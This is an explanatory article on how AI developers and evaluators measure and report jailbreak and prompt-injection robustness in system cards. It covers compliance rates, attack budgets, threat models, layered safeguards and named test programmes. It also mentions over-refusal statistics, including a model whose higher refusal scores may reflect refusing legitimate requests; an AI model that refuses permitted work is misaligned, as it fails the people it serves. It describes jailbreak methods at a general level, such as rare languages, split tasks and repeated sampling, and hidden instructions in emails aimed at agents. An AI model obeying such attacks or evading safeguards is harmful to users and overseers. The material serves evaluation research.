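# How AI developers and regulators weigh adversarial testing when they report on frontier models

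## What a compliance rate measures, and whose requests it counts

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish a report with each major model. It is usually called a system card, though some developers still use the older name, model card. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the tests found and what protections apply when the model is in use. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that these reports, once minor supplements to technical papers, are now part of how a developer answers to the public for a model.

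Most system cards contain some version of a compliance rate, the share of test requests on which the model complies with its published rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "safe completion rate", and Anthropic uses "harmless response rate". Researchers who study attacks usually publish the complement, the attack success rate. If a model complies with its rules on 99% of a set of requests, the attack success rate on that set is 1%.

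Every compliance rate has a reference population, which is the set of requests, and therefore of users, used to calculate it. The requests may come from ordinary people, from people trying to break the rules, or from both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the tester elicits the behaviour and samples responses, who the assumed attacker is, and what counts as harm. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same.

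### Attackers and layers of protection

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, uses requests designed to make a model break its rules. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a separate conversation.

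Some jailbreaks work on only one request. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body, uses "universal jailbreak" to mean one that works across a range of harmful requests. The difference matters because a real-world attack often takes several steps. Someone with a universal jailbreak can probably get help with all of them, while someone with a narrow one has to find another each time the model refuses.

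A threat model describes the attacker a test assumes, including their aim, skill, access to the model and the effort they will make. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define it as a criterion for a successful attack, a probability distribution over the harmful goals attackers pursue, and a set of conditions covering their resources, information and constraints. On this account, an attack success rate estimates a population figure, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among a wider group of patients. Comparing two rates with different threat models is then like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

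A compliance rate also depends on which safeguards the test covers. Model-level safeguards are the refusals trained into the model. System-level safeguards sit outside the model and consist of classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests and answers), account checks, and monitoring after the fact. OpenAI says it layers all of these, but its safe completion rate covers only the model, with the system-level safeguards switched off.

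A compliance rate can vary widely depending on which layer is measured. Suppose a jailbreak gets past the model's own refusals 40% of the time, and a classifier misses 5% of the resulting harmful answers. Harmful help then reaches the attacker in 2% of attempts, so the same attack gives a compliance rate of 60% at model level and 98% at system level. This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, but a prompt that fools the model may well be more likely to fool the classifier too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore treats a stack of defences as an ensemble of detectors and works out when adding another is worthwhile.

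### How the mixture of requests sets the figure

Take a test set made up entirely of harmful requests, some ordinary (a person simply asks for the forbidden thing) and some adversarial (a person uses a jailbreak). Let w be the share that is adversarial. The overall compliance rate R is the weighted average of the rates on the two groups:

R = (1 − w) × r_ordinary + w × r_adversarial

Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of ordinary harmful requests and 60% of adversarial ones. If 1% of the requests are adversarial, the overall rate of safe responses, R, is 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 60%, or 98.6%. If half are adversarial, R is 79.5%.

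The choice of w can also decide which of two models looks safer. An imaginary model B does slightly worse than model A on ordinary requests (97%) and much better under attack (90%).

| Adversarial share of requests (w) | Model A (99% / 60%) | Model B (97% / 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

The ranking flips when w passes 6.25%. When a developer reports on a mixture with few attacks, improving robustness also barely improves the published figure. With w at 1%, raising model A's rate under attack from 60% to 90% would lift R by only 0.3 percentage points.

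Real test sets don't divide cleanly into two groups. OpenAI builds its main benchmark from real conversations on which its existing models were still giving poor answers, so the requests come from ordinary use but are harder than most. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The compliance rate also depends on the mix of subjects in the test set. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking a certain model took about five hours for a narrow class of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A test set weighted towards biology would make that model look very robust.

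### Benign requests in the denominator

The formula above assumes that every request in the set is harmful. Most requests to AI models are harmless, and including them raises the rate quickly. On 1,000 harmful requests, half of them adversarial, model A gives 205 unsafe answers and scores 79.5%. With 9,000 harmless requests added, none of which can produce an unsafe answer, the model still gives 205 unsafe answers, but out of 10,000 requests, and scores just under 98%.

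A stricter definition of compliance would also count needless refusals as failures, since developers' rules generally tell the model to help with legitimate requests. If model A refuses 5% of the benign requests, that adds 450 failures and lowers its compliance rate to about 93.5%. More than two thirds of the failures are then needless refusals, but readers can't tell that from the percentage alone.

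This is a good reason to report the two kinds of error separately, as developers mostly do. Anthropic, for example, reports over-refusal of benign requests separately from harmless responses to harmful ones. Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests but would be useless. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model, a band of cybersecurity requests that the classifiers block although many are benign. A wider band blocks more of the dangerous requests.

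Benign requests can also be mislabeled as harmful in a test set, which causes the opposite error. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak benchmark and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Models that sensibly answered such questions were scored as unsafe. Of ten prompts in the benchmark's political category, the researchers judged that answering only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

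A compliance rate depends as much on who judges the answers as on which requests are in the set. The judge is usually another AI model or a simple rule, and two judges can give very different results. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three small open models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under an AI judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

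Judge error distorts the reported failure rate most when real failures are rare. If a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would on average have a reported rate of 2.9%, and about two thirds of the reported failures would be false alarms.

### Attack budgets

An attacker who meets a refusal can try again. The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of time, that a test allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

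1 − (1 − p)^K

If attempts are independent, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests will still comply at least once for about 10% of people who try ten times and 63% of those who try a hundred times.

For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports what it calls a worst-case success rate, where the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts allowed. This is the right measure if an attacker needs only one harmful answer, but confusing it with the single-attempt rate has misled researchers. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% against the same model, because the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one.

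They also sent a small Llama model the plain harmful requests from another study, with no jailbreak, 50 times each and with the randomness of its output turned up. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that study reported for the best of its 17 jailbreaks. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary randomness setting. A Llama model gave no harmful answers when sent 50 plain requests once each, but when sent each request a hundred times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, by the stricter judge's count.

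The formula is a useful yardstick, but real attempts depart from it in two directions.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how an attacker revises the prompt after each refusal and gradually finds the defence's limits, while a fixed defence does not change. A competent attacker's hundredth attempt is therefore more likely to succeed than the first, so the formula will tend to understate the danger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that worst-case robustness has to mean robustness against the strongest attacker available, one who adapts to the particular defence and has no artificial cap on computing budget. A defence tested against fixed attacks can look deceptively good. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run only one trial. A report that counts them as a hundred independent trials greatly overstates its evidence.

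Requests also differ in difficulty, which instead makes the formula overestimate how many will eventually fail. Suppose the average failure chance of 1% comes from a tenth of the requests failing 10% of the time and the rest never failing. After a hundred attempts per request, about 10% of requests will have failed at least once, whereas the formula with p at 1% gives 63%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on several well-known models. On each request, the attacker's chance of at least one success approached certainty exponentially fast, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly because a minority of them had tiny success chances.

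Published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. Independent attempts with a uniform 4.7% chance of success would have reached 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The attacks were adaptive, which presumably raised the success rates over repeated attempts, but differences in difficulty presumably lowered them by more. Evaluators have to run a hundred attempts to find the hundred-attempt rate, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate alone.

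### Three senses of "weight"

The weight a developer gives to adversarial testing can mean any of three things, and a report can score high on one and low on another.

The weight given to adversarial testing can mean the share of adversarial requests in an average (w), the prominence of the jailbreak results (in the summary or deep in an appendix), or their influence on the decision to release, delay or withdraw a model. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the dedicated jailbreak tests have their own section, outside the safe completion averages, so their share in those averages is zero. Yet robustness to jailbreaks comes second in the card's seven-point safety overview. In the Claude Fable 5 case, a jailbreak influenced decisions about the model without counting toward any average. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), reports of the jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to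 restrict access to the model, and Anthropic then withdrew it from the public.

Influence on release is the hardest of the three to see from outside, but it can be made explicit. Kaur sets out a standard decision rule, under which a developer should release a model only if the probability that it is unsafe, times the harm of releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable, times the harm of a needless delay. If an unsafe release would be a hundred times as harmful as a delay, and the developer starts from even odds, the test results have to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of a hundred. That takes 915 independent trials without a failure if the test has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 if it has to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. The same clean test result might therefore be enough to justify release when the harm is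 common and minor, but have almost no bearing on the decision when it is rare and catastrophic.

### Pool the attackers, or report them apart?

The argument for counting adversarial users in the main population is that they also use the model. Kaur describes the requests a deployed model receives as a mixture of ordinary use, misuse and deliberate attacks, so a rate that leaves out the attackers doesn't reflect the conditions the model will face. Attackers matter even if they are a small share of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

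Adversarial requests may also account for most of the harm. For model A with w at 1%, they produce 29% of the unsafe answers. If an unsafe answer to a determined attacker does a hundred times as much damage as one to a casual user (a made-up ratio, but not an absurd one for weapons or cyberattacks), adversarial requests account for about 98% of the damage.

Ordinary users and attackers are also hard to separate because the border between them is vague. Repeating a refused request hardly makes someone a hacker, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it can be enough to get an answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that small rewordings that keep a request's meaning can change the probability of a harmful answer. An ordinary user may happen to use the phrasing that an attacker would have searched for.

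The most practical objection to pooling is that nobody outside the developers knows w. Kaur compared two widely used sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts differed greatly from the queries. But those queries represent ordinary use, so they cannot show how close the attack prompts are to real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could. A developer who pools has to choose a value for w, and the table above shows that this choice can decide the result.

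Attackers also adapt, so even a correct w would not stay correct. If someone posts a working universal jailbreak online, more people will use it and it will work for all of them, which raises w and lowers r_adversarial at the same time. Nobody is trying to lower the rate on ordinary requests in the same way. The average also hides the rate under attack, which is the number a worried reader wants. A reader who sees only 98.6% can't tell that the model fails four times in ten under attack.

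On balance, the case for separate figures is stronger, mainly because readers can combine the two rates using any w they find plausible, but they can't recover the two rates from a pooled figure alone. The argument from harm is a good one, but it bears on the decision to release, and an average that counts every unsafe answer equally doesn't capture differences in harm anyway. Even with separate reporting, a developer can put the 99% in the headline and the 60% on page 90. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, addresses this by using the same judges to measure the rate with and without attacks, then reporting both rates and the difference between them, which it calls the Resilience Gap. For model A, the gap would be 39 points.

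Even when reported on its own, an adversarial rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker, because r_adversarial falls as the attack budget grows. Some testers have therefore switched from percentages to measuring the effort a successful attack takes. AISI reports how much expert time its staff need to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

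## How OpenAI reports jailbreak tests in its system cards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking Astra could therefore do more damage than jailbreaking its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

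The Astra card reports several jailbreak tests but no overall score. The tests differ in who writes the requests, what counts as a failure and which protections are on.

| Test | Source of the requests | What the score counts | System-level safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Difficult real conversations | Safe responses | Off |
| Static jailbreaks | Fixed prompts from attacker models | Refused attacks | Off |
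| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Attackers that adapt to each answer | Cases where all n attacks fail | Off |
| Mental-health simulations | Simulated users in long conversations | Messages within policy | Not stated |
| BioTIER (biology) | An outside biosecurity group | Refused requests | On |
| Gray Swan prompt injection | An outside firm's collection of attacks | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | On |

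### Difficult real conversations

The Production Benchmarks are the broadest of these tests. They cover conversations with OpenAI's own users, except the easy ones. Some of those users were presumably trying to get around the rules, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, so w is unknown even for its main benchmark. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary that accompanied the model, the hard requests that Astra handles more safely come from both production and "adversarial human red-teaming", which suggests a mixture. OpenAI states that its tests for users under 18 combine difficult examples based on real conversations with adversarial ones on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and it gives one score per subject.

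OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier "Standard" tests had become saturated, meaning that recent models scored close to the maximum. If one model scores 99.5%, a better one can gain at most half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance on a few hundred prompts. Two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", are also saturated. A third, on whether users can override a developer's instructions, will probably be the next to saturate, since Astra scores 99.99% on it.

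Replacing saturated tests makes it harder to follow progress over time. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Figures for older models in a new card may also come from later versions of those models. Readers can compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol within one card, but they can't use several years of cards to trace a trend. OpenAI separately replays past internal coding tasks to estimate how a new model will behave when used within the company.

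Biology shows most clearly how much a score depends on the prompts tested, because the card gives two sets of model-level scores for the same models. In a test drawn from synthetic prompts, red-teaming and real traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% for safety on the most severe requests and Astra scored 99.8%. In the static jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the attacks in the "severe" biology category, while Astra refused 98.2%. The first test alone would suggest that Astra modestly improved on a model that was already good, but the second suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had little resistance to these attacks.

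### Prompts written by attacker models

For the static test, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. AI models, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming agent GPT-Red, wrote the prompts under instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model refused. It includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI added to the card on September 22.

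| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend one to five points on either side of each estimate, about the width expected from a few hundred prompts per category. Sampling error therefore can't explain gaps of 30 to 90 points.

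The choice of prompts might explain a good part of the gaps between models' scores. Suppose two equally robust models each resist half of a pool of 1,000 attack prompts, with the half determined by chance. A tester tries the pool on the older model and keeps the 500 prompts that worked. On this new test set, the older model scores 0% by construction, and the newer one scores about 50%. In practice, the older model would resist a few of the prompts the second time, because models' answers vary from run to run. If the tester had started with the newer model, the result would be reversed. This selection effect can produce a large gap in scores between two equally robust models.

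OpenAI acknowledges the problem, saying that the low scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models, and that the scores don't represent performance on real traffic. It doesn't say whether it kept only the prompts that had worked, or which model each attacker was practising on, so the size of the effect on the scores is unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the older GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology (5.8% against 11.5%, with confidence intervals that don't overlap), which is consistent with a large effect. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less robust, or the attackers may have spent more of their effort on it.

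OpenAI doesn't always include the warning when it cites the figures. Two days before the release, it published a post on Astra's safeguards that gave the cybersecurity result, 91.5% against 59%, as evidence of better protection against misuse. The post didn't explain that the prompts targeted earlier models. To be fair, OpenAI picked the row with the smallest gap and Astra's lowest score.

The same selection also makes Astra look more resistant to jailbreaks because the prompts were aimed at its predecessors. Astra refused 91.5% of them, but attackers who practised on Astra itself would presumably succeed more often.

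Astra may also have learned to recognise GPT-Red's style, since OpenAI used GPT-Red in training too. To check for this, OpenAI had a "held-out" attacker, which had produced no training data, write half the prompts in each category. The published scores combine the two halves. In the worst case, where all of Astra's failures came from the held-out half, its refusal rate there would be 83.0% on cybersecurity and 94.6% on high-risk biology, so most of its robustness carries over to an unfamiliar attacker. The held-out attacker does not correct for the selection effect, because its prompts were also aimed at older models.

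OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna scores almost eight points higher than GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity and lower in every other category.

The card also contains a real example of the reversal that the earlier table illustrated with two imaginary models. Astra's average safety score on cybersecurity requests from real chats was 0.970, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983, but Astra did far better on the cybersecurity jailbreaks. If the chat scores are treated as percentages (they are averages on a scale from clearly disallowed to safe), a pooled rate would favour GPT-5.6 Sol until adversarial requests made up about 4% of the mixture. If the true gap in robustness is only ten points and selection accounts for the rest, that share rises to about 12%. The difference on real chats is small and may be noise,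 but a pooled figure could have hidden the improvement that OpenAI listed second in its safety summary.

### Attackers that adapt, and simulated users

The multi-turn jailbreak test is better evidence that Astra is more robust than its predecessors. The attackers, which OpenAI derived from its internal red-teaming exercises, probe the model and change strategy in response to its answers. They adapt to whichever model they are testing, so the older models don't face a set of prompts already tuned to beat them. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. All the GPT-6 models did better on this test than earlier models.

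OpenAI reports the worst-case rate as a curve across attack budgets. This is more useful than a single percentage because readers can look up the rate at the budget they think a real attacker would have. Graders score an answer by whether it could meaningfully help someone do harm, so a vague or wrong answer counts for less than a usable one.

Whether a worst-case rate is the right measure depends on the threat model, which OpenAI defines differently for biology and cybersecurity. In biology, its main worry is a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. It expects the novice to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and is "less concerned" about one answer slipping past one layer of defence. A test that fails the model for a single unsafe answer is stricter than that threat model requires. In cybersecurity, OpenAI assesses whole operations, including ones where a user spreads individually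 permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. Such an attack could succeed without any single answer breaking the rules, and a test that checks one conversation for unsafe answers would miss it.

OpenAI uses the word "adversarial" differently in its mental-health tests. An AI system plays a user in a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance on the model or self-harm, and the conversation changes in response to the model's replies. OpenAI calls these simulated users "realistic, yet adversarial". They represent people who may themselves be at risk, and the main concern is that the model will gradually go along with something harmful. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

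The score is the share of the model's messages that stay within policy, which is much more lenient than a worst-case rate. If 99% of messages are safe and failures are independent, about 18% of conversations with 20 model messages will contain at least one violation. Failures in a long conversation probably cluster, since one bad answer can lead to the next. Clustering would affect fewer conversations but make those conversations worse. A rate per conversation would be more informative for a vulnerable user.

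### Why most of the tests switch the other safeguards off

OpenAI says it runs the Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's own behaviour is good enough. It describes the jailbreak scores as covering only one layer of its protection.

Testing of the next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, supports this practice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested versions of the model with the same underlying weights and different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). On a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening, an early version with the system-level classifiers off rarely refused, while every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. A test of only the complete system would therefore have missed that one of its layers was barely working. SecureBio delivered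 its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6. The updated version without classifiers refused every request, and OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

But model-level jailbreak scores don't measure the safeguards that OpenAI adds in production. There, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about the answer and blocks it if it is too dangerous. For some higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for checking. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems may face tighter restrictions or a ban. In the multi-turn test, an attacker allowed a hundred attempts gets all of them, whereas in production the account might be restricted or banned first.

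Readers also can't work out the combined protection from the published results. Astra let through 8.5% of the static cybersecurity attacks, but readers can't simply multiply that by the share that the monitors miss, because OpenAI tested the monitors on a different set of conversations. That set included borderline or risky cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's investigations team and synthetic examples. Multiplying the two rates would also assume that the layers fail independently. OpenAI tries to make them independent in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, but it doesn't report how often both fail on the same attack.

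OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives vetted security teams a version of Astra that refuses less, so that they can find and fix software flaws. With this access, the share of test tasks in which Astra creates a proof-of-concept exploit rises from 2.4% to 92%. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account, and the standard jailbreak scores are a poor guide to how much help such an attacker could get from Astra.

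### How OpenAI tested the deployed safeguards

OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together in a separate programme and reported the results mostly in words. Its staff and automated systems reran known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and searched for new methods, especially ones that would work across many tasks. OpenAI reports no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. Neither the old cybersecurity jailbreaks nor the variations led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The search for new methods found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place for them.

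One part of this effort used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for nearly 23 years. This counts only the computing used by the model under attack. The figure shows that OpenAI took the search seriously, but OpenAI gives only the total, not the number of jailbreaks found. AISI's measure, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, is more useful. OpenAI's testers could also read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal safeguard policies. Outside attackers can see neither, so they would probably need more effort to get the same result.

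Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. To qualify, a jailbreak first had to get the model to help with things the policy forbids. OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model kept while jailbroken, because some jailbreaks impair a model so much that it is of little use. This is a sensible way to measure severity, but it means the result doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't name the four organisations or say how long they worked, although finding no jailbreaks in a month of expert work would be much stronger evidence than finding none in two days.

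SecureBio's test of Astra produced the card's only refusal rate from outside testing of the safeguarded system. On a benchmark called BioTIER, the safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate was still lower than the 97% to 98% it scored on dangerous biology requests in the static jailbreak test, even though that test was run with the safeguards off. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio used its own standard for what should be refused. Its list probably includes requests that OpenAI's policy allows, in which case some of the remaining 17.1% are disagreements about the rules rather than failures to enforce them. As refusals on the benchmark rose, the share of benign requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

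In the post before launch, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. An internal Safeguards Report then informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to launch. The system card includes a public summary of that report, but the summary gives no jailbreak score that Astra had to reach, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

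OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seems to bring the jailbreak results closer to that decision, at least in its layout. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) places jailbreak robustness among the safeguards in the card's preparedness assessment, which covers severe risks. The GPT-6 Astra card had put the static and multi-turn tests in a separate chapter.

### Prompt injection, where the user is the victim

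In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, whereas in an indirect prompt injection a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. A model that obeys them might send the user's private files to a stranger or make a payment. Refusing dangerous requests from users doesn't prevent this, because the user's request is innocent. The model has to carry out that request and ignore the hidden instructions.

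OpenAI tests this separately, with GPT-Red as the attacker. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% (presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol). OpenAI also had the security firm Gray Swan run 1,810 attacks from its own collection against a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. For this test, OpenAI reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

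Much of the difference between 99.79% and 8.5% arises because the first figure is based on one attempt and the second on 15. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the formula for repeated attempts can convert each figure into the other's terms.

| | Internal test, one attempt | Converted to 15 attempts | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Converted to one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
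| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 43.8% | 27.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3.1% | 8.5% | 0.6% |

The conversions are rough, and if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, the true one-attempt rates on Gray Swan's benchmark are higher than those in the last column. Still, a failure rate of around 0.6% per attempt gives an attacker with 15 tries about a one in twelve chance of succeeding. Attackers who can send emails for almost nothing will usually have more than 15 tries.

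In the table, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 between the two models on OpenAI's own test, but by a factor of only about three on Gray Swan's. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, because Gray Swan's factor is about three whether measured over 15 attempts or converted to one. The best explanation is probably that OpenAI trained Astra to resist GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red to test it, though this isn't certain because the two tests also use different attacks and safeguards. Gray Swan's attacks are imperfect evidence too, since they date from the first months of 2026 and presumably nobody wrote them with Astra in mind. But a factor of three is the better guide to how much safer Astra is against attackers that OpenAI didn't build.

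OpenAI went further when it launched "dots" on September 29. These are always-on agents that run on Astra and can read a user's email, calendar and other apps. In one test, each of 100 runs delivered 500 simulated emails to a dot, including 166 attacks from GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email based on the agent's response to each version. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 of these chains of revisions, and none succeeded.

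How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a trial. If the 2,638 attempts were independent, finding no successes would put the true success rate below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. But by Kaur's argument about adaptive testing, each chain of attempts is a single trial. Finding no successes in 100 chains shows only that fewer than about 3% of such chains would succeed. Both figures apply to GPT-Red, the family of attackers that Astra trained against.

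In manual tests, red-teamers inside and outside OpenAI found weaknesses that the automated attacks had missed. They posed as colleagues, online shops and other software agents. The dots resisted most of these attacks, including every attempt to make them send data to an outside email address. But the first round exposed problems with how they handled sensitive information and when they asked the user for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched dots while still working on other known vulnerabilities because it judged that the attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, depended on very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to repeat.

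## How Anthropic reports jailbreak tests in its system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose classifiers block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic makes two kinds of claim about misuse in the card. For everyday harms, such as drug advice, self-harm and election disinformation, it gives percentages over fixed sets of test requests. For cyber misuse, it says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and useful across many tasks. The card for Fable 5.2 followed in November and has the same chapters on cyber misuse, harmlessness and agents, judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos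 5.2* (2026).

### Plainly harmful requests

Anthropic calculates its broadest harmless response rate from the model's responses to single messages that ask for something harmful, in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian). It measures over-refusal with benign requests on the same sensitive subjects.

Anthropic runs both sets through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and on claude.ai, its consumer chat service. The API runs have no added instructions, while on claude.ai a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, including some on safety.

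| Model | Harmless, API | Harmless, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic describes the harmful prompts as clear violations of its usage policy and mentions no jailbreaks among them. The prompts therefore represent people who ask bluntly for something forbidden and give up after one message. These people differ greatly from determined attackers, and also from ordinary users, whose requests are mostly harmless.

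Anthropic doesn't say in the card how it weights the 16 areas or the seven languages in the average, so readers can't tell how much a drop in one of them would lower it. On the API, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to the illegal substances area. If the areas count equally, the score on illegal substances must have been at least 13 points lower. Disordered eating also contributed, but its 1.2-point drop would lower an equally weighted average by less than a tenth of a point. If the languages count equally, a ten-point drop in Hindi alone would lower the overall rate by 1.4 points.

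The severity of the drop on illegal substances depends on the grading, which Anthropic says is deliberately conservative. The model typically refused the explicit request, then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. The grader flagged many of these answers even though they actively discouraged drug use. A drugs charity might well approve of some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again reports a rate slightly below Opus 5's, mainly because of illegal substances.

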